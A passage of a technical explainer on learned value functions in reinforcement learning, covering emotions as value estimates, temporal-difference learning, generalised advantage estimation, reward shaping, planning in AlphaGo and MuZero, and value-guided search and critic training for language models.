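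MJ didn't pick winning colours significantly more often than healthy people did, but he was better at betting high when he was likely to win. Healthy people tended to repeat the size of their previous bet, whatever their chances, and MJ did this less. His bets also followed the learned value of his chosen colour more closely than theirs did, yet he can take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu.

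MJ shows that someone can be severely indecisive in a restaurant and still learn and use values very well. He also performed normally on the Iowa Gambling Task. But he is only one patient, and he had 29 years to adapt after a head injury that may also have caused damage too small to see on a scan. He also has angry outbursts, so he hasn't lost all emotion.

He may find a menu difficult because he has to weigh many features of each dish together. *Economic and social values in the brain* mentions recent evidence that ventromedial damage mainly affects choices where an option's value depends on how its features combine, not those where the features' values simply add up. The evidence is still thin, but if it holds up, EVR and MJ may have had more trouble combining conflicting considerations than forecasting rewards, and a better value function for each consideration wouldn't have helped them.

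### How far the analogy goes

Many emotions resemble value estimates. The translator's dread of an unpaid job comes quickly, concerns something that hasn't happened yet and counts against accepting the job. But other emotions correspond to different quantities in reinforcement learning. The pleasure of eating is closer to a reward. Disappointment compares what happened with what she expected, as a prediction error does. Regret compares what happened with what she would have got from another choice, a comparison that the basic prediction error doesn't include.

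Fear and anger are harder to fit into one number. Suppose a dog growls at the translator, and later a man pushes in front of her in a queue. Both situations might have a value of −5, but she should back away from the dog and may want to confront the man. An action-value function could capture this difference by giving backing away a higher value with the dog and speaking up a higher value in the queue. It would still leave out much of what the emotions do. Fear makes her watch the dog and tenses her muscles to run, while anger keeps her attention on the man and prepares her to argue. These changes affect what she notices and which actions occur to her before she compares any values. Damasio, too, thought that somatic markers strengthen attention and working memory as well as evaluate options.

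The idea that evolution hard-coded emotions also fits rewards better than value functions, because an agent learns its value function from experience. Sutskever gives the example of hunger, which is a poor guide where food is plentiful. Someone may correctly expect to enjoy a third slice of cake, but that pleasure is no longer a good sign of what the body needs, and predicting it more accurately wouldn't solve the problem. Byrnes's model of valence allows for both rewards and value functions, since it combines innate signals with learned guesses.

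In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala extends the analogy from emotions to values in the ordinary sense. He proposes that human values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function by carrying feelings that vary with context. For example, the idea of keeping a promise might feel good to the translator because keeping promises has usually turned out well for her. This would explain why she cares more about her client's deadline when she is at her desk than when she is with friends, and why she can't say exactly how much weight she gives to the deadline and to her friends.

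The proposal has trouble explaining why people keep values that go unrewarded. If the translator's honesty were only a forecast of reward, she should value it less each time it lost her a client. She might instead conclude that she was right to be honest and had been treated badly. Sotala could reply that other rewards, such as self-respect, maintain honesty's value. That may be true, but unless someone can identify those rewards independently, the theory could explain any value a person keeps.

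EVR is also a difficult case for the proposal that values are emotionally coloured representations, because he could still say what a psychiatrist owed a patient even though Damasio thought he had lost most of his feelings. If the proposal is right, either his feelings were more intact than Damasio believed, or he could describe a duty without valuing it. We can't tell which from his answers alone, because someone can know a moral rule without caring about it. A better test would be whether patients like him give up money or time to keep a promise when nobody is watching.

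## How does a learned value function turn a late reward into a denser signal?

Honesty might lose the translator a client this week and win her two better ones next year. By then she will have done thousands of other things, so it will be hard to tell which of them won the new clients. This is the *credit assignment* problem of working out which earlier steps caused a later success or failure. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) calls value functions an "elegant solution" to it because they estimate how good an action was before the delayed reward arrives.

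### Finding the mistake in a failed attempt

Suppose the translator sends a sample to a publisher, who accepts it (a reward of 1) or rejects it (a reward of 0) without giving reasons. This is an outcome reward because it comes only at the end. Without discounting, the value at any point is the chance that the publisher will accept the sample. That chance starts at 0.5. Looking up a legal term raises it to 0.6, and then misreading an idiom lowers it to 0.2. She sends the sample, and the publisher rejects it.

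An agent trained only on outcomes can compare the result with its usual success rate, which gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and apply that number to every step. With an accurate value function, each step gets its own prediction error:

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Outcome only | Value function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up the term | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Misread the idiom | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
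| Send the sample | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The three prediction errors still sum to −0.5, but most of the negative error is now at the idiom. One in five such samples succeeds and produces a final error of +0.8 instead of −0.2, so the errors for this step average zero, and the −0.2 doesn't mean that sending the sample was a mistake.

Training on outcomes alone also eventually teaches the agent to look up the term, because samples in which it does so succeed more often. Suppose the agent looks up the term half the time, and its chance of success is 0.6 when it does and 0.4 when it doesn't. It would need about 50 samples of each kind to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. An accurate value function shows the difference in one attempt, but the agent has to learn that function first.

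### Learning from results and learning from estimates

The *Monte Carlo* method waits until the attempt is over and moves each estimate part of the way towards the return that actually followed:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(sₜ)]

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, is the method that corrected the translator's estimate at the closed kitchen. After every step it moves the estimate by a fraction α of the prediction error δₜ, which relies on the next estimate instead of the actual return:

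V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, compares the two with a drive home that takes 43 minutes. The driver keeps revising a forecast of the total time. With α = 1, the methods recommend these corrections:

| Point in the drive | Forecast (minutes) | Monte Carlo correction | TD correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving the office | 30 | +13 | +10 |
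| Reaching the car in the rain | 40 | +3 | −5 |
| Leaving the highway | 35 | +8 | +5 |
| Stuck behind a truck | 40 | +3 | +3 |
| Entering the home street | 43 | 0 | 0 |

Monte Carlo compares every forecast with the actual total of 43 minutes, while TD compares each forecast with the next one. If the estimates don't change during the drive, the TD corrections from any point onwards add up to the Monte Carlo correction at that point. From the highway exit, for example, the TD corrections of 5, 3 and 0 minutes add up to the Monte Carlo correction of 8 minutes. But TD can make its first correction as soon as the driver reaches the car, without waiting for the drive to end.

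Learning one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*, and it can be slow when the reward is late. Suppose a three-step task always ends in a reward of 1, all estimates start at 0, and α is 0.5. After one attempt, TD has raised only the last step's estimate. The first step's estimate doesn't change until the third attempt, when it reaches 0.125. By then, Monte Carlo has raised all three estimates to 0.875. In a ten-step task, TD doesn't change the first step's estimate until the tenth attempt, and then only by about 0.001. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates TD needs can grow exponentially with the delay.

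Monte Carlo has a different weakness, which is high *variance*: a return varies widely between attempts because it depends on everything that happens after a step, including a lot of luck. But Monte Carlo estimates have no *bias*, which is error that remains even after averaging many attempts. TD estimates usually have less variance, but they are biased as long as the estimates they build on are wrong.

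If the agent stores a separate value for each state, TD eventually reaches the correct values under suitable conditions. With other ways of representing values, bootstrapping can make the estimates diverge. Murphy notes that Monte Carlo avoids this divergence but is often much less efficient.

### When bootstrapping saves data

Cheikhi and Russo (2023) explain where the efficiency comes from in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*. In their main example, a shop tests 100 designs for a web page, all of which lead to the same checkout page. Suppose 1,000 visitors see each design, 5% of them click through and 4% of those buy. A Monte Carlo estimate rates each design by its own sales. Each design produces only about two, so chance alone typically moves the estimate by about 70%.

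TD first estimates how often people buy once they reach the checkout, using all 5,000 visitors who got there from any design. It then multiplies that figure by each design's click rate. The typical error falls to about 15%.

Cheikhi and Russo prove that, with enough data, the ratio of TD's mean squared error to Monte Carlo's depends on how much different routes overlap. The ratio is the share of visits to a later state that came through the starting state, averaged over the later states that matter most. In the shop, it is about 5%. If no two routes meet before the end, it is 100%, and TD has no advantage.

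TD's advantage over Monte Carlo is greater when comparing options than when estimating the value of one. In a simulation with 120 steps and five possible states at each step, TD's squared error was about five times smaller than Monte Carlo's for the value of one state, and up to 100 times smaller for the difference in value between two states. After two routes meet, TD uses the same estimate of what follows for both, so any error in that estimate cancels out when they are compared.

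TD has this advantage only if the state leaves out some of the past. If the state at the checkout records which design the visitor saw, there are 100 separate checkout states and no data to pool across them, so TD does no better than Monte Carlo. The extra memory that lets a single reward express more goals can therefore make its value function harder to learn. A neural network can help by treating similar states alike, provided that their expected future rewards are also similar. But leaving out too much of the past can bias the estimates. If one design contains a misleading promise, its visitors may be less likely to buy once they reach the checkout, and the pooled estimate will overrate that design.

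### Advantages and the choice of λ

The policy of an actor-critic agent should favor actions that are better than its average action in the same situation. This difference is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the critic is accurate, the prediction error after an action is an unbiased estimate of its advantage. If it is inaccurate, waiting a few more steps before relying on it reduces the bias but lets in more luck. Schulman and colleagues' *generalised advantage estimation*, or GAE, blends short and long waits using a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

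Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

For the rejected sample, with γ = 1, this gives:

| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up the term | +0.1 | −0.15 | −0.46 | −0.5 |
| Misread the idiom | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.59 | −0.6 |
| Send the sample | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At λ = 0, the agent uses each prediction error by itself. At λ = 1, it uses the final result minus the critic's estimate before the step. With λ = 1, looking up the term scores −0.5 even though it helped, and only an average over many attempts will show that it was a good step. The critic then removes some noise but doesn't pinpoint the mistake in a single attempt.

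Schulman and colleagues tested GAE on balancing a pole and on simulated robots. Values of λ between about 0.92 and 0.99 worked best for the pole, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for a two-legged robot learning to walk. The robot learned a stable gait from the equivalent of 5.8 days of real time. For a four-legged robot, λ = 0.96 with a value function beat both λ = 0 and a baseline that ignored the robot's state. When the two-legged robot learned to stand up, the value function always helped, but λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well. So the value function reduced the experience the agent needed in these tasks, but mostly when the agent also relied heavily on the rewards that actually followed its actions.

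### Adding rewards along the way

A designer can also make a late reward signal denser by adding smaller rewards for progress, which researchers call *reward shaping*. The added rewards can backfire, as in an experiment described in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

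Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe form of shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the cyclist gains potential on the way towards the goal and loses the same amount on the way back, so a full circle earns no extra reward. With discounting, the added rewards still cancel over a whole attempt, except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy and so doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also show that any other added reward, except one that only rescales the original reward, can change the best policy in some environments.

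This also means that potential-based shaping cannot repair a reward that leaves out something the translator cares about. When the reward included a bonus of 2 for meeting a friend, she went to the restaurant instead of finishing her work. If the 2 came from a potential, she would gain it on arrival and lose it, adjusted for the discount, by the end of the evening, so she would stay at her desk, as she would with no bonus.

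But it can make a good plan much easier to find. At γ = 0.9, finishing first was the better plan, but its first half-hour earned −1, while walking to the restaurant earned 0. An agent that looked only one step ahead would leave for the restaurant. This changes if the potential of each state is the best value achievable from it. That value is 9.16 at the start, 11.29 after the first half-hour of work and 9 at the restaurant. Staying then earns −1 + 0.9 × 11.29 − 9.16, which is 0, and leaving earns 0.9 × 9 − 9.16, or −1.06. With this potential, the best action always earns 0 on average and a mistake immediately earns a negative reward equal to the value it will eventually lose, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead.

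In practice the potential has to be an estimate, because an agent that already knew those values would have nothing left to learn. If the potential is the critic's estimate V, the shaped reward r + γV(s′) − V(s) equals the prediction error. Schulman and colleagues therefore describe GAE as reward shaping followed by a steeper discount, γλ instead of γ. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* also describes shaping with a value estimate as a form of credit assignment.

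Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that shaping leaves the original late reward in place, so learning can still be very slow. Their method, RUDDER, redistributes that reward across the steps that led to it. A network learns to predict the return from the sequence of steps in completed attempts, and each step then receives the amount by which it changed the prediction. The total reward is unchanged, so the best policy is too. If the redistribution is ideal, expected future reward is zero, and the agent can judge an action by the average reward right after it. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER was exponentially faster than TD methods and reward shaping. It also improved scores on Atari games, especially those with delayed rewards.

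### How much a good estimate saves

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that an agent shaped with the potential Φ makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-value estimates are higher by Φ. A potential is therefore an initial guess about value, and a good guess can greatly reduce the exploration needed.

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, calculate how much a rough value estimate can reduce exploration. Their agent starts with an estimate Ṽ and a factor β, chosen so that the best achievable value of any state is at most βṼ. Suppose the agent stands in the middle of a maze, where going right is worth 10 and the estimate for the left half is 4. With β = 1.5, going left can be worth at most 6, so the agent soon stops trying it and never explores the rest of that half. With β = 3, going left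 could be worth up to 12, so the agent has to explore both sides. They prove an upper bound on the total reward the agent loses while learning. As learning goes on, this bound depends mainly on how many states the estimate fails to rule out, rather than the total number of states.

In the simulations, the agent learned faster with the estimate. It gained most in a maze with a large irrelevant half and least in a single corridor, where exploring already led towards the goal. In an open grid, errors in the estimate did little harm until they were very large, but in corridors they slowed learning considerably. The estimates were distorted versions of the true optimal values, so the simulations show how much a good estimate helps an agent that is given one, not whether an agent can learn one quickly enough to benefit.

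### What a "richer" signal contains

A value function gives an agent a number at every step instead of one at the end, but if the agent learned the function only from its own rewards and experience, the function contains no new information about the goal. On the translator's first attempt, with every estimate still at 0.5, the errors would have been 0, 0 and −0.5. The estimate can drop at the idiom in later attempts only because earlier samples with similar mistakes were rejected.

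Spreading existing information over time is still useful, because learners can waste information. The shop's Monte Carlo estimate for one design ignored what 99 other groups of visitors did at the checkout. TD learned far more from the same data. Sutskever expects this kind of speed-up.

A value function can't help if there is no information to spread. With the six-digit lock, every estimate and every prediction error is 0 until the agent finds the right code. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) reports a similar problem with multi-turn language-model agents. When every attempt at a task fails, a right-or-wrong reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. A graded reward, spread evenly over the turns, raised the average score from 0.484 to 0.563. Reducing it to three levels kept 96% of the gain, but concentrating it on particular turns lowered the score to 0.510, and shuffling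 which turns received it made almost no difference. In this case, partial credit helped because it added information, not because it was assigned to particular turns.

A value function adds information when part of it comes from outside the agent's own rewards and experience, for example from evolution. An animal can't learn from experience which levels of thirst are fatal, because it would die the first time it reached one, but it inherits a drive that makes thirst unpleasant long before that point. Yoshida and colleagues note that drive-based rewards are related to reward shaping, and cite an argument that a drive's properties fit curves of survival probability. On that view, a drive is partly an inherited estimate of the chances of staying alive.

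A critic may also draw on what a model learned from pretraining on text. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a few neurons in a language model could be enough to hold an estimate of whether an answer will be right, because a right-or-wrong reward can be predicted from a single number, the chance of success. This shows that the estimate could be compact, but it doesn't show that pretraining makes it accurate. Still, a critic built from a pretrained model doesn't have to start from nothing. It may connect a misread idiom with a bad translation before it has been trained on any rejections.

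The most direct source of extra information for a critic is a reference solution. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) train a language model to solve sudoku puzzles with a critic that can see the completed grid. Without the grid, the critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a move was good. The policy never sees the solution, and at λ = 1 the extra information changes only the noise in the policy's updates, not their average direction.

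However, the critic must not have access to the result of the attempt it is evaluating. If it did, it could predict every reward perfectly, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Schulman and colleagues update the policy before the critic for a similar reason. If the critic were first fitted too closely to the latest attempts, there would be no prediction errors left for the policy to learn from.

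### When the value function is wrong

Suppose the translator has an even chance of reading the idiom correctly. If she reads it correctly, she is certain to succeed, and if she misreads it, her chance of success falls to 0.2. Before this step, her chance is 0.6, the average of 1 and 0.2. Because both versions read fluently, the critic cannot tell them apart and gives each a value of 0.6. At λ = 0, the prediction error for this step is therefore 0 whichever way she reads the idiom. The error appears only at the step of sending the sample, so she could send thousands of samples and never learn to read the idiom correctly.

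At λ = 1, the final result counts directly. A correct reading scores 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, and a misreading scores 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 on average, so she learns despite the poor critic. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance because more data reduces noise, but bias can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

Shaping with a bad potential doesn't change the best policy, but it can make that policy much harder to find. If the initial estimates are too low, the agent has little reason to explore unfamiliar states, and Wiewiora warns that the time needed to reach a goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

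Methods that reward changes in the estimate rely on it even more. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one such method, IGPO, which credits each turn of a language-model agent with the change in the logarithm of the agent's estimated chance of success. A turn that raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 earns about +0.18, and one that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.2 earns about −1.10. According to the survey, IGPO's main limitation is that it needs a reliable estimate at every turn.

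Such estimates can be poor in practice. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a language model's critic by restarting the model's attempts at mathematics problems from intermediate points and counting how often they succeeded. In one attempt, the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, and its chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Across many attempts, the critic did about as well as guessing at whether the chance had risen or fallen. It was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% by the end.

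## How much does a learned value function help planning?

Training uses a value function to evaluate steps the agent has already taken, while a planner uses one to evaluate steps it has only simulated. Suppose the translator has a free day of twenty half-hour steps, with ten possible actions at each. A computer that checked a million of the 10²⁰ possible plans per second would need about three million years to compare them all. A planner can instead simulate all 1,000 sequences of three actions and use the value function to estimate the value of the situation each one leads to. It adds the rewards along the way, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the new situation. Planning the whole day this way takes about 20,000 evaluations.

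A planner would need only one step of lookahead if its value function were perfect, but would have to simulate every sequence to the end of the day if it were useless. Real value functions are somewhere in between, so it matters how much their errors worsen the planner's choices.

### What a value error costs

Suppose the estimates are never wrong by more than ε. If the agent looks one step ahead, its return falls short of the best possible by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), a standard result that *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends it to h steps. If the planner has an exact model of its surroundings and always finds the best sequence,

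loss ≤ 2γʰε / (1 − γʰ)

With γ = 0.9, the limit is 18ε for one step of lookahead, 5.4ε for three and 1.1ε for ten. For tasks with a fixed number of steps H, *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) derives a similar limit of 2Hε/h for h steps of lookahead, where ε is the largest error in each value update. For a twenty-step day, the limit is 40ε with one step of lookahead and 10ε with four.

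A planner with a learned model also mispredicts the results of its actions. The full formula has a term for these errors, and searching deeper doesn't reduce it. If the highest possible value is the value of receiving the highest reward at every step forever, the term is the same at every depth. Deeper search therefore reduces the error from a poor value function but not the error from a poor model.

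The formula also uses the largest error in any situation, which may be much bigger than the typical one. A value function can be nearly right in most situations and badly wrong in a few, and a planner that compares thousands of situations is likely to come across those few.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

A game of Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and lasts about 150 turns, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves. DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional player on the full-sized board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how two neural networks reduced the number of sequences it had to search. A policy network, trained on human games, picked out promising moves, and a value network estimated who would win from a given position. The researchers trained the value network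 on 30 million positions, each from a different game, because training it on whole games had led it to memorise the results instead of learning to judge new positions.

AlphaGo used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeatedly simulates lines of play from the current position. At each turn in a line, the program added a bonus to each move's average evaluation so far and chose the move with the highest total. The bonus was larger for moves to which the policy network gave a higher probability, and it shrank each time the program tried the move. When the line reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a *rollout*, a quick game played to the end with a cruder policy. It then updated the averages for every move in the line. After many simulations, it played the move it had tried most often.

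The researchers removed parts of the program and rated each version on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games:

| Version | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| Complete program | 2890 |
| No value network | 2416 |
| No rollouts | 2177 |
| No policy network | 2077 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1517 |

Adding the value network raised the program's rating by 474 points, and the complete program won 95% of its games against the version without it. But the version with only rollouts beat the version with only the value network 61% of the time, so in 2016 the learned estimate could not yet replace playing games out.

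A rollout also estimates value, so every version that searched had some kind of value estimate. The table shows what AlphaGo gained by learning a value function in advance. Much of that gain was speed. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as a set of rollouts with AlphaGo's strongest policy and took 15,000 times less computation.

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from games against itself. It dropped rollouts and used only its network to evaluate positions (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2024). AlphaZero applied the same method to chess. According to *Chess AI*, its network learned to predict the result of each game and how often the search had tried each move. Each search therefore produced training data for the network that guided the next search.

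### Planning as a source of training data

AlphaZero knew the rules of its games. Its successor, MuZero, had to learn a model of them. The model predicts rewards, values and good moves, but not what the board or screen will look like. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested where MuZero benefits from planning. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, and Go on a small board. An untrained agent scores 0% on their scale and the full MuZero scores 100%:

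| Use of deep search | Median score |
| --- | --- |
| None (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it gave the policy better moves to copy and led the agent to more useful experience. After training, the policy could usually act almost as well without search. The main exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. Searching only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban.

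Every version in this experiment had a value function, so the scores measure the effect of adding planning to one, but not how much the value function itself helps.

The same is true of the Atari 100k test, the best-known comparison of how quickly agents learn. It gives an agent 100,000 actions, or just under two hours of play, in each of 26 games. A score of 0% matches random play and 100% matches an average human. EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero, reached a mean of about 190% and a median somewhat above 100%. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, runs a tree search before every action and still held the record in July 2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). Agents that use a learned model to train the policy, without tree search, have scored lower. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 156.6% and a median of 71.3% for its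 own agent, and 125% and 49% for the widely used DreamerV3.

Agents can also do well on this test without planning. BBF learns action values with a large network and has no model of the game. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), a new version, MeanQ-BBF, clearly outscored a scaled-up BBF. The published curves cover only BBF agents, so they don't show whether MeanQ-BBF has overtaken EfficientZero V2.

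### Searching for answers with language models

A language model's step-by-step reasoning forms a similar tree, with partial solutions in place of board positions. The simplest way to use more computation on a question is *majority voting*, which samples many answers and picks the most common one. A learned scorer can also rate the finished answers, either to choose the one with the highest score (*best-of-N*) or to give higher-scoring answers more weight in the vote. Value-guided search scores partial solutions to decide which ones to continue. It is often done with *beam search*, which extends several partial solutions, scores the extensions and keeps the best few.

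In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model on 2.5 million attempts at maths problems and used it to guide a small DeepSeek model on problems from four school competitions. A single answer was right 19.4% of the time. With 256 answers per problem, majority voting reached 39.7%, voting weighted by the value model reached 43.2%, and guided search followed by a weighted vote reached 45.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from sampling and voting. The value model added six percentage points, 2.5 of which came from using it while the answers were being generated.

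The value model scored the text only once every 4,096 tokens (word fragments) and used less than 1% of the computation. Its guidance helped less with a stronger model. For a DeepSeek model about nine times larger, guided search scored 61.0% and majority voting 59.6%. On one of the four competitions, majority voting scored higher, 67.0% to 59.6%. The value model had been trained on the small model's attempts, so the larger model's reasoning may have been unlike its training data.

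*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) found no benefit from guided search on 23 sets of maths problems. Choosing the best of eight finished answers gave 72.7% accuracy, beam search 71.9% and majority voting 71.4%, although the tree searches generated considerably more text. Near the end of a solution, the reward model's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the answer was right, but ten steps earlier it was only 0.37. Search depends on those early scores, which the best-of-eight method can ignore.

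Their scorer was a *process reward model*, which judges whether each step is correct. That is different from a value, because a correct step may make no progress. A model that keeps restating the problem makes no mistakes and never solves it. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, compared the two kinds of score on five sets of maths, science, common-sense and logic questions. The computation is for one problem from the MATH set, in trillions of operations:

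| Method | Average accuracy | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 47.9% | 2.1 |
| Majority vote of 25 answers | 56.2% | 44.6 |
| Weighted vote of 25 finished answers | 59.4% | 253.1 |
| Beam search by step correctness | 46.0% | 338.9 |
| Beam search by predicted success | 58.7% | 211.4 |
| The same, with a final majority vote | 60.7% | 216.5 |

Beam search that scored steps for correctness did worse than generating a single answer and used about 160 times as much compute. Replacing that score with a value function, which estimates eventual success, raised accuracy by almost 13 points. But guided search with a final vote beat judging finished answers by only 1.3 points. Both methods used a scorer several times larger than the model that wrote the answers. With the compute used for the weighted vote, majority voting could have used about 140 answers instead of 25, so the table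 favors the methods with a scorer.

All three studies used small models and questions whose answers a computer can check. They do not show how much value-guided search would help an agent with tasks such as booking travel or editing a large program, where many actions are hard to undo and a planner may not be able to simulate the results.

### Why more search can make results worse

Suppose the translator is choosing a restaurant. She knows that her usual place is worth 6. Several unfamiliar places are each worth 4, but her guess about each is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. If she considers one of them, it looks like a 7 half the time and she goes there, so her dinner is worth 5 on average. If she considers five, at least one looks like a 7 about 97% of the time, and the average falls to about 4.1. Her guesses are right on average, but she picks the place with the highest guess,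 which is usually an overestimate. Similarly, a planner that compares more situations more often chooses one it has overestimated.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, calculate when this effect takes over. They assume that one of n candidates is correct, that it is better than the others by Δ, and that every score has random noise of typical size σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates is then too high by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), using the natural logarithm. This exceeds Δ once the number of candidates passes

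n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

The limit is about 8 candidates if the gap is twice the noise and 91 if it is three times the noise, so a slightly better scorer can support a much wider search.

Their experiments with three language models fit this pattern. When the search scored partial solutions by the model's own confidence in its text, keeping four instead of one left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the others' by 5.4 and 3.9 points. With a process reward model as the scorer, the same change raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The researchers lacked the resources to test keeping more than four partial solutions, so they did not find the number at which the process reward model stops helping.

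The formula probably overstates the harm from equal noise, because it assumes that only one candidate is correct no matter how many the model produces. If a fixed share of candidates is correct and all scores are equally noisy, a larger pool can only help, since a higher top score is more likely to belong to a correct answer. More search can hurt only if the scores are biased toward certain wrong answers or the errors are larger in the situations that search reaches.

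There is good evidence for larger errors in value estimates. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak and Dalal (2021) added tree search to trained Atari agents and often got lower scores, even with an exact simulator of the game. The search led the agents into situations where their value estimates were very inaccurate. Hamrick and colleagues found that performance collapsed when they replaced MuZero's usual search with one that tried every action equally. This also happened with an exact simulator, so errors in the learned model were not the cause. The value function had learned mostly from moves the policy favored, and its estimates for other moves were poor.

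A learned value function can also make a language model lose good solutions before it finishes them. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) measured how often at least one of a model's solutions was right. On the hardest MATH problems, value-guided search beat unguided sampling by 7 points when the model produced one solution but trailed it by 24 points when the model produced 32. This measure favors unguided sampling, because someone still has to find the right answer among the 32. But in 77% to 89% of failed searches, the value function had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

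### Keeping search away from bad estimates

One remedy is to use the policy to limit which moves the search explores. MuZero's usual search concentrates on moves to which its policy assigns high probability, and it deteriorated much less than the search that tried everything. In unfamiliar mazes, however, MuZero's scores still began to fall after 125 simulations per move with its learned model, and at 3,125 with an exact simulator.

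Another approach is to train the value function on the situations that search produces, as AlphaZero does. Hallak and Dalal trained some Atari agents from scratch with tree search, and these outperformed the ordinary versions in several games. For agents already trained, they subtracted a penalty from the value of paths the agent had rarely taken, which often more than doubled the scores.

The same idea works for finished answers. Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) trained a small network to reproduce part of a reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Where the small network fails, the answer is unusual and the reward model is probably less reliable, so they lowered the answer's score. With 512 answers per question on a set of school maths problems, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. For the translator, subtracting 2 from her guess about every unfamiliar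 restaurant would be enough, because the best-looking one would drop from 7 to 5, but she would also miss an unfamiliar restaurant that really was worth 7.

A planner can also follow the scores less strictly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of selection methods, true quality rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, and recommends hedging against errors in the score. Fadeeva and colleagues do this by accepting each proposed step with a probability that depends on both its correctness score and its predicted success. At their best setting, a step has a 35% chance of being accepted if the two scores multiply to 0.9, but only a 0.1% chance if they multiply to 0.5. After five rejections, the method picks one of the rejected steps, favoring those with higher scores. With a final majority vote, it reached 63.1%, compared with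 60.7% for the best beam search, but used about a third more computation.

When questions differ enough from a reward model's training data, it may be best to ignore the model's scores. On a set of difficult questions unlike the maths problems, Yu, Wu and Block's reward model picked a correct answer from 512 candidates only 1.7% of the time. Lowering the scores of unusual answers raised this to 11.0%, and choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model's scores raised it to 22.1%.

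## Do learned value functions make language-model training more sample-efficient?

Poor value estimates can make both search and training worse. In 2025 many developers of reasoning models stopped training critics for this reason and because critics require a lot of compute. Several research groups have since brought critics back in new forms.

### Training with and without a critic

When a language model learns to reason by reinforcement learning, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token. The reward is usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong, so the value of an unfinished response is the chance that the model will end it with the right answer.

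*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) trains a critic to estimate this chance at every token. It uses GAE to turn the estimates into advantages and limits how far each update can move the policy. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) keeps the limit but drops the critic. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation.

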